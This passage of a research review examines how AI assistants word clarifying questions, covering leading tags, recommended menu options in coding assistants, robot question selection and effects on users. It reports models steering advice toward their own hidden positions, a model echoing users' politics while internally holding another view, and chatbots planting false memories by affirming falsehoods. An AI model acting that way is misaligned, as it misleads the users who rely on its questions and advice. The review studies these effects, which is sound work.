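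In another example from the same research, the question's wording looks more like it came from an expected answer. SparkMe plans ahead by simulating how a conversation might continue. Before one question to a simulated legal professional, it predicted a reply about using AI to "stress-test my own assumptions". It then asked a question that suggested thinking of AI as a kind of "stress test", and the simulated professional repeated the phrase. Anugraha and colleagues present this as an example of useful planning. It is only one case, and the phrase could have come from earlier in the conversation, but it shows how a predicted answer might influence a question's wording and how the reply might then seem to confirm the prediction.

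*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) compared questions by GPT-4o with questions by trained interviewers who were asking people how they find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails or clinics. Raters judged whether each question was relevant, clear and likely to get an informative reply. GPT-4o's questions did no worse than the interviewers' questions, and did better when both the model and the human writers were told to avoid common interviewing mistakes. A leading question such as "You chose that apartment for the price, didn't you?" could still score well on relevance and clarity, so these ratings show little about how often either group asked leading questions.

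### Instructions to be neutral

Many AI interviewers have instructions about wording. The prompt for Interview-GPT, another system that Anugraha and colleagues tested, tells the model not to offer people "associations, suggestions, or ideas" for their answers, and to restate those answers mainly in people's own words. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used similar rules in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, a study in which a model interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration policy. Their prompts told the model to take no position and to ask follow-up questions that didn't steer people towards a preferred answer.

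Under such instructions, neutral wording doesn't show that the model has no expectation, any more than a lawyer's neutral question in court does.

But neutral wording doesn't always need a specific rule. The MimiTalk interviewer prompt that Anugraha and colleagues printed has rules about covering the topics and keeping the conversation natural, but none against leading questions. MimiTalk still scored slightly better than SparkMe. Telling a model that it is a professional interviewer may be enough to make its questions fairly neutral. If so, an assistant without that role might word its questions differently.

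The same instructions may also affect models differently. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their prompts with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, the interviews lost focus and ran much too long, so the team went back to GPT-4o. The problem was the number of questions rather than their neutrality, but it is a reason to retest wording rules whenever the model changes.

### Advice that leans towards the model's own opinion

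The best evidence that a model's wording can reflect its own position comes from research on advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first had each model choose a side six times, alternating the order of the two options. Then, in new conversations, they asked it to argue for one side or to help a user who already leaned towards one.

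All six models could argue for either side at nearly full strength. But when a user asked for help thinking through a hypothetical case, the model's own choice affected the reply. Replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model's choice, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the replies that criticized the user's position, the model didn't say it had a view of its own.

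Someone who reads many such replies could therefore learn something about a model's position from what it criticizes. But a neutral reply is hard to interpret, because the model may or may not have a strong position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave almost equally neutral advice on public policy, each avoiding a verdict in about 88% of replies. When forced to choose, Sonnet took a strong position on only 4% of the questions, while Muse did so on 73%.

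A model can also adopt the user's opinion while still representing its own internally. Ministral 14B almost always followed the user's political views. Yet a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was 88% accurate at identifying the side Ministral itself had chosen, compared with a baseline of 53%.

This study doesn't settle how models word clarifying questions. The models were giving opinions about what someone should do, whereas an assistant asking about duplicates is trying to find out what the user wants. It may expect the user to want them removed without preferring that itself. A clarifying question is also much shorter than advice, so it has less room for one-sided arguments. The method carries over most directly, since the researchers established each model's position separately before looking for signs of it in the replies.

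### How models respond to tag questions

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, studied the opposite situation, in which a user asks a leading question and a model answers. The 106 models answered yes or no to questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's preference for one couldn't affect the overall result. The table shows how often the models agreed, on average.

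| Plain question | Plain | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

For the first type of question, older models tended to agree slightly more when the user added "right?", while newer ones in five of six model families agreed less. Claude Fable 5's rate of agreement fell by 32 percentage points. When the user instead said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Both wordings show that the user prefers Luna, so the newer models seem to be reacting to "right?" itself rather than resisting the user's preference.

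Training may account for some of these reactions. Parikh tested four series of open models at different stages of training. None of the base models, which had only learned to predict text, agreed clearly more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but all four series did after further training to act as assistants.

These results concern how models interpret a user's wording, and what leads a model to write a tag may differ from what shapes its response to one. The results do show that models can treat a tag differently from a plain statement of the same preference. So we can't safely assume that "right?" in a model's own question means what it would from a person.

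### Menus in deployed assistants

Coding assistants often ask clarifying questions through a menu. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude writes both the questions and the options. It can send one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, and can let the user select more than one option. The documentation advises developers to add an "Other" choice for typed answers. According to *Structured Input Showdown*, a developer's comparison of coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code adds this choice automatically.

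Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has a similar tool. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the tool can ask one to three short questions, with an optional free-text answer. In the code that added the tool, the developer Shijie Rao told the model to list its recommended option first and label it "(Recommended)". In January 2026, Rao (2026) also removed "Other" from the model's instructions and made it a separate setting, so the model no longer had to write that option.

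Under Codex's *Plan prompt*, which covers how to plan a task with the user, the model should offer two to four mutually exclusive options and recommend a default that fits "the user's apparent goals". If the user doesn't answer, the model should go ahead with that default. OpenClaw, another assistant, also uses the "Recommended" label, and an example in its documentation records the user's answer as "Staging (Recommended)".

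Each part of a menu could reveal what the assistant expects or influence the answer.

| Part of the menu | What it could reveal | How it could influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | Which readings the assistant considered | The user may settle for the nearest reading on the list |
| Single choice | That the assistant thinks the user wants only one | The user can't ask for two |
| Order | Which option the assistant favours, if it follows a rule | The user may stop at the first acceptable option |
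| Recommended label | Which option the assistant would choose | An undecided user may accept it |
| Free-text answer | Very little, if every menu has one | It offers a way out, but takes more effort |

In the spreadsheet example, a four-option menu could list all four of the assistant's interpretations. A user who wanted customers' names removed would have to type that under "Other". If the assistant had thought of a fifth interpretation, it would have had to drop one, combine two or split the menu into several questions, so a missing option doesn't prove that the assistant never considered it.

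The label "recommended" doesn't show how probable the assistant thinks an option is. The assistant could recommend removing duplicates whether it gives that reading of the request a probability of 0.95 or only 0.28, slightly ahead of three other readings.

The recommended option may even be the less likely one. In the earlier example of old files, deleting needed files had a loss of 100 and keeping unneeded ones a loss of 10. If the assistant thought there was a 20% chance that the user needed the files, the expected loss would be 20 for deleting them and 8 for keeping them. It should recommend keeping them, although it thinks the user probably doesn't need them. The Codex instruction to match the user's goals ties the recommendation more closely to what the user probably wants, but doesn't require a probability.

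The rule for unanswered questions has the strongest effect. If the user doesn't answer, Codex goes with its initial guess, without new evidence about whether it was right.

### Why a model might ask a leaning question

Suppose an assistant asks, "You want the duplicates removed, don't you?" It may expect the user to say yes. It may instead be repeating the user's words, for example if the user complained about duplicates in another file. Or it may be using a common English phrasing that the model learned from its training text, or the developer may have instructed it to suggest an answer.

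These explanations can overlap. A user who writes "there are duplicates everywhere" gives the assistant both good evidence of duplicates and the word "duplicates". To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to change one possible cause while holding the others constant.

| Explanation | What should change the wording |
|---|---|
| The model's belief | New evidence in the file, with the same message from the user |
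| An echo of the user | Different words from the user, with the model's probability unchanged |
| A habit of English | Neither of these, so leaning forms appear equally often at every probability |
| A prompt template | Different instructions from the developer |

So far, the clearest evidence is for the template, since the Codex code includes an explicit request for a recommendation. But instructions don't fully control the wording, because *Structured Input Showdown* reports that models rewrite question text that developers give them.

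### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could make several copies of a spreadsheet, with anywhere from zero to hundreds of repeated rows. They would pair each copy with different user messages, only some of which mention duplicates. They would also tell the assistant to be neutral, tell it to recommend an answer, or give it no instructions about wording.

Researchers would then measure the assistant's probability for each combination in new conversations, so that writing the question couldn't affect the result. They could ask the assistant many times which reading the user meant, changing the order of the options, and count its choices. Watching whether it deletes rows would be a poor test, because it might avoid a risky deletion even if it thought the user wanted one.

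Researchers could also ask yes/no questions, but they would need to ask each one in both directions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that older models tended to answer no whatever the question meant. In English, changing a choice between A and B into a yes/no question raised the number of "no" answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Some models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) said yes only 15–20% of the time when asked whether using a tool was a wise choice. When the question was reversed, they said yes 9–26% of the time, with one exception at 43%.

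This habit could badly distort the measurement. Suppose the assistant says yes 20% of the time both to "Does the user want the duplicates removed?" and to "Does the user want the duplicates kept?" The first result implies a probability of 0.2 for removal, and the second implies 0.8. The average is 0.5, so a researcher who asked only the first question would wrongly conclude that the assistant expected a no.

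Next, the assistant would write a yes/no question about whether to remove the duplicates. Because the subject is fixed, only the wording can reveal what the assistant expects. Researchers would record whether it used a plain question, a negative question, a tag question or a statement, and whether a yes meant removing the rows or keeping them. In a separate part, the assistant would write menus, and researchers would record the order of the options and any recommendation. Repeating the test with a choice such as that between American and European date formats would show whether the results depend on deletion being risky.

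If an assistant's expectations affect its wording, it should ask more questions that lean toward one answer as the probability it assigns to that answer moves away from 0.5, even when the user's message and the developer's instructions stay the same. Comparing cases with the same probability but different messages would show how much the assistant echoes the user.

Finally, people who hadn't seen the file would read each question and estimate how likely the assistant thought a yes answer was. Others would make the same estimate from a neutral version of the question. If the first group's estimates were no closer to the measured probabilities than the second group's, the wording would have revealed nothing that readers could use.

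The formula for expected information gain (EIG) can also measure how much the wording reveals about the assistant's belief. In a made-up example, suppose the assistant is equally likely to have a high or a low expectation of a yes, and adds a tag 30% of the time when its expectation is high and 10% when it is low. A reader who sees a tag should put the chance of a high expectation at 75%. But only a fifth of the questions have tags, and the absence of one lowers the chance only from 50% to about 44%. On average, knowing whether a question has a tag would provide about 0.05 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the assistant's expectation.

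Open models would allow a more direct test of cause. Pradhan and colleagues altered the internal activity that represented a model's agreement with the user, which reversed the advice of two of the three models they tried. Researchers could do the same with activity that represents an expected yes. If tags became more common while the file, the user's message and the instructions stayed the same, neither an echo nor a template could explain the change.

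## How an assistant's questions affect its users

An assistant's question can change what a user believes and does, whether or not its wording reflects what the assistant expects to hear. In one series of studies, people worked out what a robot was unsure of from its questions alone, though the robot had chosen questions to make this easy. In a 2026 experiment, people who had answered an assistant's clarifying questions spent less time checking its recommendations and accepted more of them, including faulty ones. Questions with a false premise can lead people to remember things that never happened. None of these studies compared a leading and a neutral version of the same clarifying question, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

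### What people infer from a robot's questions

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) studies a robot arm that learns people's preferences by showing them two movements and asking which they like better. The questions used movements rather than sentences, so people could learn about the robot only from what it chose to show.

In the paper's main example, a robot putting away dishes has already learned where to stack them but not how high above the table to carry them. To ask a question with high expected information gain (EIG), it might show the person one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The robot learns from the answer which height the person prefers. But the person may think the robot is still confused about stacking, because the two movements differ in that as well.

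To predict such mistakes, Habibian and colleagues summarize what the robot has learned as z. For each feature of the task, such as height, z contains the average value the robot would aim for and a spread that shows how unsure it is. The person estimates z from the last k questions:

P(z | last k questions) ∝ P(z) × Π P(Q | z)

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here Π means the person multiplies the values for the k questions, and μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of each feature across the two movements in question Q. The first line is Bayes' rule, as for the listeners described earlier. The second line assumes that people expect the robot to show movements like the ones it would make, differing only where it is unsure.

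For the dishes, the robot might aim for a distance of 0 from the stack with a spread of 0, and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. Two movements that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, match this exactly. If one of them instead left the dishes at a distance of 1, the average distance and its spread would both be 0.5. According to the formula, a robot with these beliefs would ask the mismatched question only 61% as often as the matching one. A robot that maximizes EIG doesn't choose questions this way, so a person who assumes it does will misread its questions.

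Habibian and colleagues tested the model online with 50 people. The robot's task involved three preferences: its height, its distance from a ball and whether it finished above a bowl. After watching three questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood each preference. They gave lower ratings to the preferences the robot was unsure about than to the others, both when it was unsure only about height and when it was unsure about height and distance from the ball.

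The robot had chosen whichever questions the model predicted would be most revealing. The study shows that people can interpret questions designed to be revealing, but not that they would correctly interpret questions chosen only to gather information. In a follow-up, another 50 people understood the robot about equally well whether each question covered all the preferences or just one. Questions that cover every preference might be harder to follow when there are more than three.

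### Gathering and revealing information together

A question that reveals what the robot has learned may gather nothing new, so Habibian and colleagues scored each question on both:

Score = EIG + λ × P(z*)

P(z*) is the probability that the person, after seeing the question, would assign to what the robot has actually learned. The weight λ sets how much this matters compared with EIG. The table shows how the choice of question could change in the dish example.

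| What the robot maximizes | Movements shown | What the robot learns | What the person is likely to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG | One stays low and stacks the dishes, the other stays high and doesn't | The preferred height | The robot is unsure about height and stacking, which is wrong |
| Revealing | Both stack the dishes, one going low then high and the other high then low | Nothing, because the average heights are equal | The robot is unsure only about height |
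| Both | Both stack the dishes, one staying low and the other starting high | The preferred height | The robot is unsure only about height |

If the person answers consistently, each new answer eventually adds less information and EIG falls towards zero, so the revealing term dominates. The robot therefore first gathers information and later mostly shows what it has learned.

In simulations with a robot arm and a self-driving car, some questions were chosen both for expected information gain (EIG) and to reveal what the robot had learned. The robot learned as quickly from these as from questions chosen only for EIG, and they revealed as much to the simulated people as questions chosen only to be revealing. Questions chosen only for EIG revealed no more than random ones, and the robot learned about as slowly from questions chosen only to be revealing as from random ones. Real people might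 understand less, because the simulated people interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them. The simulated people also had to remember about three questions, because one at a time didn't reveal enough.

Ten people then taught a real robot three tasks by answering eight questions per task. They found the combined robot's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused than those of a robot that maximized expected information gain. There was no significant difference in how well they thought the two robots' final behaviour matched their wishes, though a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

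A second study, with ten new people, tested whether the extra understanding was useful. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen for EIG, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences, including the two it had learned. With the combined method, they recognized that it had learned everything except the cup.

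In the other task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. With the EIG robot, nobody felt confident enough to stop before the limit of twelve. With the combined robot, participants stopped after about six. The EIG formula doesn't count this benefit because it measures only what the robot learns.

### From movements to sentences

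*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested a robot that tells people what it is unsure about. The robot had already watched people demonstrate a task. For example, someone showing it how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot detects this gap and starts with a prior that is concentrated for the laptop and flat for the distance to people. It then chooses pairs of movements by expected information gain (EIG), which favours pairs that differ in that distance. With each pair, the robot says it is uncertain about this feature and asks the person to focus on it.

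In simulations with few questions, the improved prior did up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In a study with real users, the prior and the spoken explanation each significantly improved the robot's estimate of what people wanted, and they worked better together than alone. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) also found that telling people what a robot is learning can improve their teaching and increase their trust.

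The robot's explanation shows what it is unsure about without suggesting an answer. An assistant could do the same by saying "I'm not sure which copy of each duplicate to keep", whereas asking "You want the newest copies kept, don't you?" would also show which answer it expects. People told to focus on one feature may overlook a problem elsewhere. Merker and colleagues assume that people will ignore the other features when they answer.

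The combined method also has a verbal equivalent. If an assistant is sure the user wants duplicates removed but unsure which copies to keep, it could ask, "When I remove the duplicates, should I keep the oldest copies or the newest?" Like the robot's best question about the dishes, this question shows what the assistant considers settled and asks about the rest.

But the question also presupposes that the user wants duplicates removed. This wording reveals the assumption but can make it harder to correct, because a user who doesn't want them removed has to reject the premise instead of answering. In the interviews that Swann and colleagues reanalysed, people almost never did that. The robot's question has a similar weakness. Both movements it offers stack the dishes, so someone who didn't want them stacked couldn't convey this by choosing one.

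### What people check after answering

Answering a clarifying question may affect how carefully people check what the assistant says next, even when the question's wording doesn't suggest an expected answer. *Is That Clear?* tested this with 180 people, who each considered an assistant's recommendations for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half received it straight away.

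Each recommendation had three parts, and each part involved a fixed requirement and an open preference. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. For participants who chose to install it themselves, the faulty version matched that choice but required a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the problem by comparing the recommendation with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

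Everyone saw one correct recommendation and two with one fault each. For those who answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. The table shows how often people accepted each recommendation unchanged.

| Recommendation | Without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 60% |
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty | 39% | 52% |
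| Fault in a part the assistant asked about | | 60% |
| Fault in the other part | | 43% |

The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty recommendations was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, without making them much better or worse at telling correct ones from faulty ones. Participants who answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

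The location of the fault mattered. When it was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about, 43% of participants accepted the recommendation, close to the 39% among people who weren't asked anything. When it was in a part the assistant had asked about, participants also described it less often in their requests for changes (23% of cases, compared with 37%).

The researchers suggest two explanations. Answering a question may make the matter feel settled, or people may look less closely at a paragraph that follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because paragraphs about matters the assistant hadn't asked about followed a preference chosen at random. A future study could base everyone's recommendations on preferences they had stated in an earlier survey, then have the assistant ask questions of only half of them.

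The experiment's questions had fixed, fairly neutral wording. They offered two options, each with an advantage and a drawback, and marked neither as recommended. People can therefore check less even when the wording is neutral, but the experiment can't show whether leading questions would reduce checking further. The researchers also prepared the questions in advance, so participants weren't responding to an assistant's actual expectations about them.

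The questions probably also led to recommendations that suited participants better, since participants asked for a change because of a personal preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% without questions. Nobody had to live with the lock or pay for the trip, though, and people might check more carefully when a decision has real consequences.

### Questions with a false premise

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) put false information in the questions themselves, whereas the faults in *Is That Clear?* were in the recommendations. They showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery, and three quarters of them then answered 25 yes/no questions about it. Five of the questions contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although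 they had arrived on foot.

Some participants answered questions on an online form, some answered a chatbot that followed a script, and others answered a chatbot that also commented on their replies using GPT-4, an old OpenAI model. The table shows the share of the five false details that participants reported as real soon afterwards and a week later.

| How participants answered the misleading questions | Same day | A week later |
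|---|---|---|
| They weren't asked any | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The form and the scripted chatbot didn't differ significantly, so the false premises seem to have mattered more than whether a chatbot asked the questions. The comments added about 10 percentage points. A week later, only people who had used the commenting chatbot still had significantly more false memories than people who hadn't been asked any questions, partly because false memories had nearly doubled in the latter group.

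The researchers instructed that chatbot to affirm the false details. When a participant agreed that there was a camera where the car had stopped, the chatbot called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle. When another doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that the answer didn't match the records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who worked on the study, described slipping falsehoods into a seemingly unrelated question as one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, according to The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*.

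In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) followed this up with a study of 180 people who read a news-style article. Some then discussed it with an honest chatbot or one that mixed in false claims, some read an honest or misleading summary, and the rest did neither. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false details and the fewest true ones. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the misleading summary had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The honest chatbot didn't have the same effect as the misleading one, so conversation alone doesn't explain the result.

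Neither experiment measures the effect of ordinary clarifying questions, because the researchers planted the falsehoods and, in the robbery study, had the chatbot affirm wrong answers. But an assistant could include a false premise by mistake, for example by asking "Did the app crash before or after you installed the update?" when the user hadn't installed one. The scripted chatbot is the closest comparison, since it asked questions without commenting on the answers. However, participants could rely only on their memory of a short video, whereas a user can often check the app or open the file.

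### Weighing disclosure against steering

Whether it helps to reveal an assumption depends largely on what the user already knows. For example, someone who created a mailing list and knows that two people called J. Smith live at the same address can object as soon as the assistant suggests merging their entries.

Pranav M R and colleagues point out that an assistant that doesn't ask has to rely on its prior assumptions, which may include negative stereotypes. A question can also help a user notice a choice they had overlooked. For example, one person who asks for a picture of a city may imagine skyscrapers and smog, while another imagines gardens around every building, and neither may realize that the request needs more detail.

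An undecided user may agree with a leading question, which makes a yes less informative. In an invented example, an assistant estimates a 0.7 probability that the user wants to keep the newest copies. It asks a neutral question, and the user says yes. If users answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, the probability should rise to about 0.95.

Now suppose the assistant asks "You want the newest copies kept, don't you?" and this wording makes half of users say yes regardless of what they want. A yes should then raise the probability only to about 0.80, but an assistant that ignores the effect of its wording will still raise it to 0.95. The leading wording also reduces the question's EIG from 0.46 bits to 0.16, a loss of about two thirds.

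The wording of a question can change people's answers without changing what they want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people compare two courses of action by a particular standard, such as the total reward collected or the quality of the decisions. Changing only the question brought people's answers closer to the intended standard, though the effect was significant only for some standards in some settings. The researchers did this openly, to make the answers easier for a learning system to interpret. The same approach could mislead an assistant that treats the answers as a direct record of users' preferences.

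The formula that adds EIG to a revealing term assumes that people's answers depend on their preferences and not on what the question reveals about the robot's beliefs. That may be reasonable for someone who already knows how high to carry the dishes. But a more revealing question could make an undecided user's answer less informative, so an assistant would need to include that effect when it calculates EIG.

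An assistant could reduce the conflict by revealing its assumption only after the user answers. It could ask neutrally which copies to keep, then reply, "I'd assumed you wanted the newest ones, but I'll keep the oldest." The user would have answered without a hint and could still correct a misunderstanding. Some users might then doubt their answer, as many of the children did when an adult who knew where the sticker was asked them again, so the assistant should make clear that it is only reporting its earlier assumption.

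Disclosing an assumption won't help much if users stop checking once they have answered. *Is That Clear?* recommends that assistants do extra checks on whatever they have asked about, because users seem least likely to notice faults there. It also suggests showing users which requirements the assistant has checked. Before deleting rows from a mailing list, for instance, the assistant could show the instruction "keep everyone who ordered this year" beside the rows it plans to remove.
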